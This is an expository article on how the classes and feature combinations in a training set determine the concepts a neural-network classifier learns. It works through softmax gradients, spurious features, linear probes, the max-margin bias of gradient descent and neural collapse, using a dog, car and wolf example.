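# How the contrasts in a training set shape the concepts a classifier learns

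## What a classifier learns, and what a contrast is

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "dog" and "car". In machine learning, engineers collect examples, attach the right answer to each one (its label), and let an optimisation procedure adjust the program until its answers agree with the labels. Nobody writes down what a dog looks like, so what the classifier counts as a dog depends on the dogs in the collection, the surroundings in which they appear, and the other classes. This matters because people use classifiers on inputs that the collection did not cover, and often reuse a trained classifier's inner workings for a different task.

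Suppose an engineer trains a classifier on photographs of dogs and cars, and it makes almost no mistakes. Its only possible answers are "dog" and "car", so it will most likely label a photograph of a wolf "dog". The engineer then adds wolves as a third class and trains a new classifier from scratch, using the same dog photographs with the same labels. Whether the concept of a dog has changed between the two classifiers depends on what we mean by the concept and on what the wolves added.

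### From photograph to label

Most research on this question uses neural networks. A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which uses adjustable numbers called weights to turn one list of numbers (its activations) into the next. The first layer takes in the pixels of the photograph, and the layers before the last one turn them into a list that is typically hundreds or thousands of numbers long. This list is the network's representation of the photograph, written $\phi(x)$ for an input $x$. A feature is a property of the input, such as fur, pointed ears or snow on the ground, though many papers also use the word for the numbers in the representation.

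From the representation the last layer computes one raw score for each class, called a logit. For class $k$ it is

$$z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k,$$

where $w_k$ is a list of weights belonging to that class and $b_k$ is a constant. Logits can be any size, positive or negative, so a further formula, the softmax, turns them into probabilities:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes only the classes on the list, so their probabilities always add up to one. A network with only "dog" and "car" on its list cannot output "neither", so any probability it does not assign to "car" for the wolf goes to "dog".

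Training also needs a measure of error, the loss. The usual one is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over the $n$ training examples:

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

An example adds about 0.11 to the sum if its correct class gets a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if that probability is 0.1. The optimiser changes the weights of all the layers in small steps to lower the sum.

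A network can do well on its training data by memorising them, so engineers hold back part of the collection as test data and measure accuracy on that part after training. The test data usually come from the same source as the training data. In the example they are more dogs and cars, so even a perfect test score doesn't show how the network would classify a wolf. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution when it comes from conditions or classes that the training data did not cover. The wolf is out-of-distribution for the first of the engineer's two networks.

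### Contrasts between classes and between combinations of features

A contrast is a difference that the training data requires the classifier to respond to. Adding the wolf class creates one. With only dogs and cars in the collection, a network can label everything correctly by responding to fur, legs, or the absence of wheels. Wolves also have fur and legs and no wheels, so once they are added, the network has to respond to a feature that distinguishes dogs from wolves. A class of teapots would also have added a contrast, but fur would be enough to tell dogs from teapots. Wolves require the network to use a further feature because they are a confusable class, one whose members resemble dogs.

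But the network may not respond to the difference the engineer had in mind. Suppose every dog in the collection is indoors and every wolf is on snow. The network can then tell them apart perfectly by the snow alone. The collection already has all the classes it needs, but it lacks photographs of dogs on snow and wolves indoors. Adding them makes snow useless for telling the two classes apart, so the network has to respond to the animal.

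In the standard vocabulary, photographs that share a label and a kind of background form a group. The animal's shape is a core feature because it determines the label in the intended task, even when conditions change. Snow is a spurious feature because it predicts the label well in this collection but poorly in general. A decision rule that relies on a spurious feature is called a shortcut.

Neither kind of contrast can replace the other. If a training set contains dogs and cars, each photographed both indoors and on snow, a network can't use snow to tell them apart, but it also doesn't need to learn how dogs differ from wolves. If the set also includes wolves but shows each class only in its own type of scene, the network must separate dogs from wolves, but it can do so using the background.

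Psychologists ask the same question about people. Altenhof and Lupyan (2025), in *The role of contrast in category learning*, taught students made-up names for four families of shapes arranged in a circle, so that each family had two neighbours. Everyone learned all four names, but the wrong option during training always came from the same neighbour, so some students learned A against B and others learned A against D. When students later misnamed a shape, they chose the name of the neighbour they had not learned it against more often than the name of the one they had. Their similarity judgements are harder to interpret, because a family's two neighbours were not equally similar to it to begin with.

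### What "the learned concept" can mean

The concept may be the boundary between inputs that the classifier labels "dog" and inputs that it labels something else. We can test it by feeding in new inputs and recording the labels. Researchers who study class unlearning, which tries to delete a class from a trained network, have run real versions of the wolf experiment in reverse. To judge whether a deletion has succeeded, they train a second network from scratch without the class, for comparison. *Unlearning Isn't Forgetting* (Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Wang and Sundaram, 2025) did this with CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network trained without automobiles tended to label them as trucks. The researchers also fitted a simple classifier that used only the truck logit to separate trucks from the other eight classes, and it put about 90% of the automobiles on the truck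 side.

Leaving out other classes has similar, though less neat, effects. Kodge, Saha and Roy (2023), in *Deep Unlearning*, found that a network trained without cats labelled a large number of cats as dogs. In *Toward Efficient Data-Free Unlearning* (2024), a network trained without dogs labelled many dogs as cats, horses and deer. An ordinary test on the remaining classes would have missed these errors, because it has no photographs in the region where the boundary changed. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, accuracy on the nine remaining classes, averaged over the choice of missing class, was 94.7% for the network trained on all ten classes and 94.8% for the network trained on nine.

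"What a classifier learns" can instead mean the features it uses. We can test whether it uses a feature by changing only that feature and seeing whether its answer changes, for example by replacing the grass under a dog with snow. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) made this kind of edit in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*. They used Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, in which the task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds. In one version of the training data, every waterbird was on water and every landbird was on land. On test images that included the missing combinations, the network's worst-group accuracy (its accuracy on the group where it did worst) was 38.4%, but it was 94% when the same birds were on a plain grey background. So the network had been relying on the background for many of its answers,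 though it could go by the bird itself when the background was blank.

An edit meant to remove a feature may still leave evidence about it. Kirichenko and colleagues also worked with a dataset called Dominoes, where each image has a handwritten 0 or 1 in its top half and a second picture below. They removed the digit by blacking out the top half, but noted that a classifier may treat the black half as evidence for a 1, because a 1 usually has fewer white pixels than a 0.

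Finally, the concept may be whatever the representation contains, whether or not the last layer uses it. Researchers usually test for this with a linear probe. They freeze the network, run inputs through it, and train a new linear classifier to predict some property from the activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) notes that the method is convenient because the probe does not affect the network's own training and because fitting it is a convex problem, so the fit cannot get stuck in a poor local solution. The engineer could probe the dog-and-car network for the difference between dogs and wolves, or between poodles and beagles, even though its training labels never distinguished them.

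Using the representation for another task, called transfer, tests much the same thing with a practical aim. *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (2026), a study of plankton images, fitted a separate probe at many points inside a network that removes noise from images. It then used the representation from the point with the most accurate probe for later tasks.

### Why one test does not settle the others

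A classifier's labels do not always show which features it uses. Two networks trained on photographs of dogs, cars and wolves might tell dogs from wolves differently, one by the muzzle and the other by the snow. If every new photograph from the engineer's source also shows dogs indoors and wolves on snow, the two networks will give the same labels. Only an edited photograph or one with a missing combination, such as a dog on snow, will reveal the difference.

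We also can't tell what else a network has learned from the feature it uses. The clearest case is the Dominoes experiments by Kirichenko and colleagues. Each image had an easy digit on top and, below it, the picture that determined the label. Depending on the version of the dataset, the lower picture was a 7 or a 9, a coat or a dress, or a car or a truck. Networks trained on images whose two halves always agreed relied entirely on the top digit, and their worst-group accuracy was 0% on test images that included mismatched halves. Yet a linear classifier fitted to the frozen representation, on data with all combinations equally common, recovered the lower picture with high accuracy for the digits and the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks.

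That split result is more informative than the Waterbirds figure. The Waterbirds networks were pretrained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose classes include many kinds of bird, so they may have learned about birds from contrasts in ImageNet.

Retraining only the last layer, on data with a better balance of groups, is now a common way to reduce a classifier's reliance on shortcuts. It changes the decision boundary but leaves the representation fixed. It therefore works only if the original training put the core features into the representation, as Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) state in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Another training method, group DRO, minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average loss. According to *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022), most of its gains come from better weights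 in the last layer, so more accurate predictions for rare groups are weak evidence of a better representation.

Inferring the classifier's behaviour from a successful probe is the least secure step. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cautions that a layer can carry information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The information may not even come from training. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used images of a large letter built out of small copies of another letter, and probed an untrained network with random weights. A probe on the last convolutional layer, fairly late in the network, identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% by chance. Training the network to name the large letter made the small one harder to recover, but the probe still did better than chance. So if a probe can separate dogs from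 wolves inside the dog-and-car network, the engineer should try the same probe on an untrained copy before attributing that separation to the training data.

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, give a mathematical reason for the caution. With enough random features, a linear probe can recover almost any smoothly varying property of the input. In their simulation, a probe could recover two hidden coordinates almost perfectly from random networks only about 100 units wide. They suggest also measuring how much of the variation in the activations the property accounts for. At a width of 1,024 units, this was about 20% for a random network, 78% for trained networks, and 99% when training also penalised large weights. The ordinary probe was close to perfect on all of them.

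## Why the loss rewards only what separates the classes present

When the engineer added wolves to the collection, the dog photographs and their labels stayed the same, but the loss on those photographs changed. We can see why by rewriting the cross-entropy using only differences between logits.

### The loss as a sum over rivals

Take an example whose correct class is $y$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula for $p(y \mid x)$ by $e^{z_y}$ turns the numerator into 1, so the loss on the example is

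$$\ell = -\log p(y \mid x) = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{z_k - z_y}\Bigr).$$

Each class other than $y$ contributes one term, which shrinks as the correct logit rises above that class's logit. *Rewards as Labels* (2026), a paper on training language models, interprets each term as pressure to widen the gap between two logits. With only dogs and cars in the collection, the loss on a dog photograph is $\log(1 + e^{z_{\text{car}} - z_{\text{dog}}})$. Adding a wolf class adds the term $e^{z_{\text{wolf}} - z_{\text{dog}}}$ inside the logarithm. No term compares the photograph with a class missing from the collection or with a fixed standard of what a dog looks like. Adding 100 to every logit would not change the loss.

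Other losses share this property with cross-entropy. *Unified Binary and Multiclass Margin-Based Classification* (Wang and Scott, 2023) studies the family of losses that treat all classes alike and depend only on differences between logits. The family includes several losses used for support vector machines, an older type of classifier. It excludes squared error between the logits and fixed targets, because that loss depends on the size of each logit.

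Wang and Scott also derived the limit of the loss as the gap between the correct logit and one other logit grows. For three classes the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-g_1} + e^{-g_2})$, where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the amounts by which the correct logit exceeds the other two. As $g_1$ grows, its term goes to zero and leaves $\log(1 + e^{-g_2})$, the ordinary two-class loss. So including a class that the network already separates easily from the correct one barely changes the loss.

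### How hard each rival pulls

The optimiser changes the weights according to the gradient, which is the list of slopes of the loss with respect to each adjustable number. We can start with the logits. Differentiating the loss with respect to a rival's logit gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_k} = \frac{e^{z_k - z_y}}{1 + \sum_{j \neq y} e^{z_j - z_y}} = p(k \mid x),$$

and the slope for the correct class is $p(y \mid x) - 1$. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) puts both cases in one rule: the slope is the predicted probability minus the label, where the label is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The slopes add up to zero, as *NPCFace* (2020), a paper on face recognition, points out. The downward pressure on all the rivals together therefore equals the upward pressure on the correct class.

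A rival's pull on an example, meaning the size of this slope, is the probability that the network currently gives that rival. The ratio between the pulls of two rivals $j$ and $k$ is $e^{z_j - z_k}$, so a rival whose logit is 5 higher pulls about 148 times as hard. Confusable classes pull hardest because they get most of the probability that the correct class doesn't. All the pulls on an example shrink in proportion to $1 - p(y \mid x)$. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) treats this as a nuisance when researchers use gradients to trace a language model's output back to its training data, because confident predictions leave almost no gradient.

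Which classes are confusable depends on the network as well as the data. At the start of training the logits are roughly equal, so a network with three classes, dog, wolf and car, assigns each a probability of about one third. On a dog photograph, the loss gradient on the car logit is then about as large as the gradient on the wolf logit. The wolf gradient becomes larger only once the network has learned to tell animals from cars.

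Some systems choose among so many possible answers that computing every term of the loss would take too much computation, so engineers train them against a small sample of wrong answers. They often choose hard negatives, which are wrong answers that closely resemble the right one. The same formula helps explain why this choice is sensible, since the wrong answers with the highest probabilities contribute most of the full cross-entropy gradient. *Understanding Hard Negatives in Noise Contrastive Estimation* (2021) shows that the gradient from such a sample is a biased estimate of the full gradient, with an error that depends on how engineers draw the sample.

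### How shared features drop out of the weights

A logit is $w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$, so the gradient of the loss with respect to $w_k$ is its slope with respect to the logit times the representation $\phi(x)$. According to course notes on softmax regression from the University of Edinburgh, the resulting step moves each class's weight vector parallel to the input, by an amount proportional to the label minus the predicted probability. A dog photograph therefore adds a multiple of its whole representation, including fur and legs, to the dog weights.

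The shared features drop out because the other classes' photographs subtract them again. This is easiest to see in the first step of training. Suppose the $K$ classes have equally many examples and all the weights start at zero, so that every class gets probability $1/K$. If we keep the representation fixed and average over the training set, the weights of class $k$ move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{K}\,(m_k - \bar{m}),$$

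where $m_k$ is the average representation of class $k$ and $\bar{m}$ is the average over all the examples. A feature with the same average in every class vanishes from this difference. The formula also shows how a new class can change the dog weights when the dog photographs stay the same, since the new class shifts $\bar{m}$.

In later steps the probabilities are unequal, so the terms may not cancel exactly. But a feature that has the same value in every example still cannot help separate the classes. Its weights only shift each class's logit by the same amount in every example, which the constant $b_k$ already does.

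### What Bayes' rule leaves over

We can also ask where training would end up with unlimited data and a flexible enough network. The average cross-entropy is then lowest when the network outputs the true probabilities $p(y \mid x)$. For two classes $a$ and $b$, Bayes' rule gives their ratio as

$$\frac{p(a \mid x)}{p(b \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)} \cdot \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}.$$

Here $p(x \mid a)$ measures how common the input $x$ is in class $a$, and $p(a)$ is the share of all inputs that belong to $a$. The logarithm of the left-hand side is the logit gap $z_a - z_b$, so the ideal gap depends on $p(x \mid a)$ and $p(x \mid b)$ only through their ratio.

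Now split the input into a part $s$ that has the same distribution in both classes and a remaining part $d$. Then $p(x \mid a) = p(s)\,p(d \mid s, a)$, and the same holds for $b$, so $p(s)$ cancels:

$$\frac{p(x \mid a)}{p(x \mid b)} = \frac{p(d \mid s, a)}{p(d \mid s, b)}.$$

If dogs and wolves have four legs equally often, a classifier can separate them without learning how common four legs are. A generative classifier models $p(x \mid a)$ and $p(x \mid b)$ separately, so it must also learn this frequency.

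What remains can still depend on $s$. Dogs and wolves may face the camera at the same angles equally often, but the angle affects how long a muzzle looks, so a good classifier would take the angle into account. The shared part disappears completely only if $d$ is independent of it within each class. The cancelling also applies to one pair of classes at a time, so fur may cancel between dogs and wolves but not between dogs and cars.

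### The directions that separate the classes

Linear discriminant analysis, a classical statistical method, turns this ratio into explicit weights. It assumes that the inputs of each class form a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud around a mean $\mu_k$. It also assumes that all the clouds have the same covariance $\Sigma$, a table of how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. The logarithm of each class's density contains the squared term $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^\top \Sigma^{-1} x$. This term is the same for every class, so it cancels from the ratio and leaves

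$$z_a - z_b = (\mu_a - \mu_b)^\top \Sigma^{-1} x + \text{constant}.$$

The classifier therefore separates the two classes along a single direction, $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_a - \mu_b)$, the inverse covariance times the difference of the means. The scikit-learn software manual's page *Linear and Quadratic Discriminant Analysis* also gives the formula for each class $k$, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}\mu_k$ and constant $-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_k^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_k + \log p(k)$.

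A feature with the same mean in both classes gets no weight if the features vary independently of one another, but it can still get weight if it is correlated with a feature whose mean differs. Suppose a fur score tends to be higher in brighter photographs, and dog and car photographs are equally bright on average. The classifier can then use brightness to correct the fur score. If both features have variance 1, their correlation is 0.5, and the class means differ by 4 in fur only, the weights are about 5.3 for fur and −2.7 for brightness.

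The number of classes limits the number of independent directions in which their means can differ. Two means lie on a line and three lie on a plane. In general, according to the scikit-learn documentation, $K$ means lie in a flat space of at most $K - 1$ dimensions. We can pick any class $c$ as a reference and write the difference between any two means using their differences from $\mu_c$, since $\mu_a - \mu_b = (\mu_a - \mu_c) - (\mu_b - \mu_c)$. There are only $K - 1$ differences from $\mu_c$, and fewer independent ones if, say, three means lie on one line.

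The same limit holds for the last layer of any softmax network, because the network's probabilities depend on the representation only through the $K - 1$ logit gaps. A network with ten classes and a 512-dimensional representation uses at most nine directions in that space to assign labels, and the dog-and-car network uses one.

### Dogs, cars and wolves in numbers

A small example shows how much a new class can change. Suppose each photograph has two features: $x_1$ is high for animals and low for vehicles, and $x_2$ describes the shape of the muzzle, with cars scoring zero. The class means are $(4, 1)$ for dogs, $(0, 0)$ for cars and $(4, -1)$ for wolves. Each feature has variance 1 and varies independently of the other, and the classes are equally common. The formulas above then give these logits, leaving out a constant that all the classes share:

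$$z_{\text{dog}} = 4x_1 + x_2 - 8.5, \qquad z_{\text{car}} = 0, \qquad z_{\text{wolf}} = 4x_1 - x_2 - 8.5.$$

A classifier trained on dogs and cars uses only the difference $z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{car}}$, which has weights $(4, 1)$ and bias $-8.5$. For a typical wolf at $(4, -1)$, this difference is $16 - 1 - 8.5 = 6.5$, so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of $1/(1 + e^{-6.5}) = 0.9985$. When wolves are added as a class, the classifier also uses $z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{wolf}} = 2x_2$, where the first feature cancels. For the same wolf, this second difference is $-2$, and the probability of "dog" falls to 0.12.

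| Input | Training classes | p(dog) | p(car) | p(wolf) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical dog | dog, car | 0.9998 | 0.0002 | – |
| Typical wolf | dog, car | 0.9985 | 0.0015 | – |
| Typical dog | dog, car, wolf | 0.8806 | 0.0002 | 0.1192 |
| Typical wolf | dog, car, wolf | 0.1192 | 0.0002 | 0.8806 |

The two-class classifier labels about 94% of all the wolves "dog", while the three-class classifier labels about 15.5% of them "dog". Both use the same formula for the dog logit, so the drop comes entirely from comparing it with an extra logit. If the added class had been teapots with a mean at $(-4, 0)$, there would have been no such drop, and the typical wolf would still get a probability of 0.9985 for "dog".

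The dog-and-car data give a small reward for the muzzle feature, because dogs and cars also differ in it. Without that feature, the best classifier's error rate would rise from about 2.0% to 2.3% on dogs and cars. On dogs and wolves, it would rise from about 16% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The pulls differ even more. For a photograph at the dog mean, the three-class classifier gives wolf a probability of 0.119 and car about 0.0002, so wolf pulls $e^{6.5}$, or about 665, times as hard as car. The loss on this photograph is 0.0002 with two classes and 0.127 with three. These numbers describe a classifier that has finished training. Its weights have stopped moving because the pulls from all the examples balance, with typical dogs pushing the wolf logit down as hard as typical wolves push it up. The figure of 665 therefore shows how much wolf outweighs car in the gradient from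 this one photograph, not how fast the weights are changing.

Adding wolves also changes the first step of training. With only dogs and cars, the overall average is $(2, 0.5)$, and subtracting it from the dog mean gives the direction $(2, 0.5)$, so the dog weights start out four times as large on the animal feature as on the muzzle. With wolves included, the average is $(2.67, 0)$ and the direction is $(1.33, 1)$, so the ratio is only 4 to 3.

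### The boundary that gradient descent approaches

The clouds in this example overlap, so no classifier can label every photograph correctly, and the loss has a lowest point at finite weights. But large networks can often label all their training data correctly. When a linear classifier can do so, the data are linearly separable and the loss has no lowest point, because doubling all the weights of a classifier that makes no errors doubles every gap and lowers the loss. Many boundaries make no training errors, and the loss can approach zero with any of them.

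Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved which one gradient descent approaches. This is the basic optimisation procedure, which takes small steps down the slope of the loss. Their main theorem covers a linear classifier with two classes, labelled $y_n = 1$ and $y_n = -1$, and no constant $b$. After $t$ steps the weights are

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\log t + \rho(t), \qquad \hat{w} = \arg\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \ \text{ subject to } \ y_n w^\top x_n \geq 1 \text{ for every } n,$$

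where $\rho(t)$ grows much more slowly than $\log t$. The vector $\hat{w}$ defines the maximum-margin boundary, the one whose distance to the nearest training example is as large as possible. As the weights grow, their direction tends towards that of $\hat{w}$, whatever weights training started from.

Once the classifier labels an example correctly by a wide gap, the example contributes to the gradient with a factor of about $e^{-\text{gap}}$. When the nearest example has a gap of 10 and another has a gap of 20, the nearest contributes about 22,000 times as strongly. As the weights grow, all the gaps grow in proportion, which increases this difference until only the examples nearest the boundary, called support vectors, affect the direction of the weights. Soudry and colleagues illustrated this with 16 points, of which four were support vectors. Removing the other 12 would not have changed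 the boundary that training approached.

For several classes they proved a matching result for almost all separable datasets. The weights approach the solution of

$$\min \sum_k \lVert w_k \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_{y_n}^\top x_n \geq w_k^\top x_n + 1 \ \text{ for every } n \text{ and every } k \neq y_n.$$

Each rival class adds one constraint to each example. If the engineer removes the wolves, every dog photograph loses its constraint against the wolf class, and the wolf photographs' constraints disappear too. A constraint that an example satisfies by more than the required amount doesn't affect the solution, so when wolves lie much closer to dogs than cars do, most of the constraints that shape the dogs' side of the boundary will be against wolves.

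The classifier approaches this boundary very slowly. The remaining error in direction typically shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$, so going from a thousand steps to a million only about halves it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes late training as mostly increasing the size of the weights while slowly rotating their direction. Soudry and colleagues saw something similar in an image network trained on CIFAR-10. Between 400 and 4,000 passes through the data, its error on held-out images fell only from 9.1% to 8.9%, while its loss on them rose from 0.77 to 1.18. One explanation, based on the theory, is that larger weights make the remaining mistakes more confident.

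The result also depends on the optimiser. In one of their simulations, Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, still had a different boundary after two million passes. Adding a constant $b$ also changes the limit slightly, because the procedure then keeps $b$ small along with the weights.

### What changes when the network learns its features

These linear results take the inputs to the classifier as given. *Implicit Bias of Spectral Descent and Muon on Multiclass Separable Data* (2025) explicitly assumes that the representations of the training data are fixed and only the classifier on top of them learns. But in a deep network, the earlier layers change the representations throughout training.

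The logit-difference form of the loss and its gradient hold for any softmax network, however it computes its logits. They also give the slope of the loss with respect to the representation itself:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \phi(x)} = \sum_{k \neq y} p(k \mid x)\,(w_k - w_y).$$

The loss therefore pushes each example's representation only along the differences between class weights, and the most probable incorrect classes have the most influence. The dog-and-car network has only one such difference, so the loss pushes every photograph's representation along the same line.

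The representation can also hold features that don't separate the classes present. The loss doesn't directly reward a feature that all the classes share, but it doesn't penalise the network for keeping one either, and even networks with random weights carry a good deal of information about their inputs. All photographs pass through the same earlier layers, so a training step that improves the representation of one photograph can change unrelated features of others. The network may also need a shared feature to compute one that separates the classes. To compare the muzzles of dogs and wolves, for example, it may first have to find the head, which both animals have.

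The maximum-margin theorem carries over to deep networks only in special cases. Soudry and colleagues note that it applies to the last layer if the representation eventually stops changing and separates the classes. It also applies when only one layer is learning, if the network labels all its training data correctly and each unit eventually stays either on or off for each example.

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, studied networks in which all the layers learn and multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. Many common designs have this property if they have no bias terms. Once such a network fits all its training data, further training never decreases a smoothed version of its margin, measured relative to the size of the weights. The direction of the weights tends towards points that satisfy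 the standard conditions for a maximum margin, but in a deep network, points that don't maximize the margin can satisfy those conditions too.

Even from the best solution to the margin problem that Lyu and Li analyse, it would be hard to tell which features a network uses. The problem favours small weights across all layers, and Soudry and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows in general what a preference among weights implies about the function the network computes. If both the muzzle and the snow separate dogs from wolves in the training data, neither theorem predicts which a deep network will use.

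## Distinctions the labels never asked for

The dog-and-car network does not need to tell a poodle from a beagle during training, but it may still be able to. Researchers have run two kinds of experiment to test whether networks learn such distinctions. In one, they train a network on coarse labels, such as "dog", and test it on fine labels, such as "poodle" and "beagle". In the other, they train it on one set of classes and test it on classes absent from the training data. The main results date from 2020 to 2023 and come mostly from convolutional networks, which were then the usual design for images.

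### Neural collapse

In 2020 Papyan, Han and Donoho gave the name neural collapse to what happens when engineers keep training a classifier after it stops making errors on its training data. *Neural Collapse*, Kothapalli's 2022 review of the work that followed, lists four effects. The representations of the training examples in each class move closer to their mean. The class means spread out until they are all equally far apart. The last-layer weights for each class line up with that class's mean, and the network ends up assigning each input to the class with the nearest mean.

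If we measure the $K$ class means from the overall mean, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches $-1/(K-1)$. Two classes therefore end up at opposite points, and three at the corners of an equilateral triangle. If a network trained on dogs, wolves and cars collapsed completely, all its training photographs of dogs would have the same representation, whether they showed poodles or beagles. That representation would be as far from the one for wolves as from the one for cars.

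The loss explains part of this. For a fixed last layer, it is a convex function of the representation, so the loss at the mean of several representations is never higher than the average of their losses. Moving all the dogs to their mean therefore can't raise the average loss, but it may not lower it either. The dog-and-car network uses only one direction of its representation to assign labels, so if the representation has 512 dimensions, poodles and beagles can differ in the other 511 without changing the loss.

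A penalty on the squared length of the representations would remove this freedom, because the average squared length equals the squared length of the mean plus the variance around it. Proofs that representations must collapse often include such a penalty. Many also treat each training example's representation as a list of numbers that the optimiser can choose freely. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) point out in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* that the photographs then play no part in the mathematics. Such a proof can't show whether a real network, which has to compute the representation from the photograph, keeps some of the differences between poodles and beagles.

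Supervised contrastive learning, another way of training on labels, penalises those differences directly. It compares images with one another instead of with class weights. Let $s_{ij}$ be a score for how similar the representations of images $i$ and $j$ are, let $P$ be the other images with the same label as $i$, and let $N$ be the images with different labels. The loss for image $i$ is

$$\ell_i = -\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} s_{ip} + \log\Bigl(\sum_{p \in P} e^{s_{ip}} + \sum_{n \in N} e^{s_{in}}\Bigr).$$

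Suppose image $i$ is a poodle, and $P$ contains one other poodle and one beagle. If both scores are 5, the first sum inside the logarithm is about 297. If the other poodle scores 6 and the beagle 4, the average is still 5, but the sum rises to about 458, which raises the loss. So for a given average similarity, the loss is lowest when a poodle is equally similar to every dog. The loss reaches its minimum when all the images of a class share one representation, which researchers call class collapse. A real network may not reach this minimum.

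### What survives inside a collapsed class

Papyan, Han and Donoho's result concerned training images. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) asked whether the representations of new images also collapse. They measured the average squared distance of a representation from its class mean, divided by the average squared distance of the class means from the overall mean. Complete collapse would make this ratio zero. They trained three families of network on five image collections until the training loss was almost zero. The ratio became very small on the training images in many but not all cases, and it never became negligible on the test images.

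If test images did collapse, training on coarse labels would erase the finer distinctions within each label. Hui and colleagues imagine ten kinds of image that carry only two labels, with five kinds under each. If every image landed on one of two points, a classifier using the frozen representation could assign only one kind to each point, so it could get at most 20% of the images right.

In another version of this experiment, they trained a network to separate four kinds of vehicle from four kinds of animal in CIFAR-10 and saved copies of it at different stages. They then fine-tuned all the layers of each copy on the eight original classes. The copies whose representations of the training images had collapsed further reached lower accuracy. A smaller test, in which a network learned to separate odd from even handwritten digits before learning all ten, showed the same pattern. The more collapsed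 copies had typically also trained for longer, so another effect of long training, such as larger weights, might explain part of the drop.

Yang and colleagues found much more detail left within each label. They merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs: airplanes with dogs, automobiles with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. When they trained a network on the merged labels, its representations of the images collapsed into five clusters, as the theory predicts, but each cluster contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes. The researchers used a clustering program to split each cluster in two without the original labels, then fitted a linear classifier to the ten resulting groups. Once they had matched the groups to the original class names, the classifier labelled about 93% of the test images correctly, nearly as many as a network trained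 on all ten labels. The smaller clusters remained after 1,000 passes through the data.

The groups here came from the representation alone, so this result avoids one weakness of ordinary probes, which can succeed because researchers train them on the fine labels.

However, the merged labels removed few of the distinctions the network had to make. Ten classes form 45 pairs, and the network still had to separate 40 of them. To tell "airplane or dog" from "cat or ship", for example, it had to distinguish dogs from cats and airplanes from ships. Four of the five pairs it could ignore combined an animal with a vehicle, which are easy to tell apart anyway. In the experiment by Hui and colleagues, the network only had to separate animals from vehicles, so 12 of the 28 pairs shared a label, including the easily confused ones, such as automobiles and trucks.

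### New classes

A class that is missing from training altogether is a different test, because no label forces its members together with those of another class. Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, argue that collapse helps here. For two classes with mean representations $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, they measured

$$V = \frac{\text{Var}_1 + \text{Var}_2}{2\,\lVert \mu_1 - \mu_2 \rVert^2},$$

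where each variance is the average squared distance of a class's representations from their mean. A small $V$ means that each class forms a tight clump well away from the other, so a few labelled examples are enough to place a boundary between them.

They trained networks on between 5 and 60 classes, froze the representation, and fitted a new last layer to tell five unseen classes apart. With more training classes, $V$ was larger on the training classes because the task was harder, but it was smaller on the unseen classes, and accuracy on those classes rose. On a benchmark drawn from ImageNet, their best version reached about 75% accuracy with five labelled images per class, where guessing would give 20%.

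This is consistent with the finding that collapse hurts transfer. Collapse raises $V$ when poodles and beagles share the label "dog", because it brings their two means together, but $V$ falls when two unseen classes each shrink towards their own mean. The unseen classes also didn't collapse completely, and on most of the datasets they stayed much less tightly clustered than the training classes.

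Galanti and colleagues also proved a bound on the average $V$ for unseen classes. They assume that the training and unseen classes are random draws from the same population, and that the network keeps all the class means some minimum distance apart. Under these assumptions, the gap between training and unseen classes shrinks as the number of training classes grows.

The most discouraging evidence comes from an experiment that did not meet the first of these conditions. *CrossTransformers* (Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman, 2020) uses the term "supervision collapse" for the loss of any information that the training task doesn't need. The paper studied prototypical networks, which classify an image by comparing its representation with the average representation of a few labelled examples from each class. On ImageNet classes left out of training, the paper's version was right 46.4% of the time.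 An ordinary classifier trained on those classes scored 84.2% on a comparable test.

To study how a network fails on new classes, Doersch and colleagues trained a prototypical network on 712 ImageNet classes and took 1,000 query images from 130 other classes. For each query, they retrieved the nine images with the closest representations from a pool of 130 images from every training and test class. Only 34.1% of the queries had even one neighbour from the correct class, while 55.3% had two or more from a single training class. For some pictures of screws, for example, the neighbours included buckeyes, a nut that grows on trees. The researchers suggest that the network had learned image patterns that gather each training class into a tight group, and that these patterns affected its representation of a new object too strongly when the object happened to show one of them.

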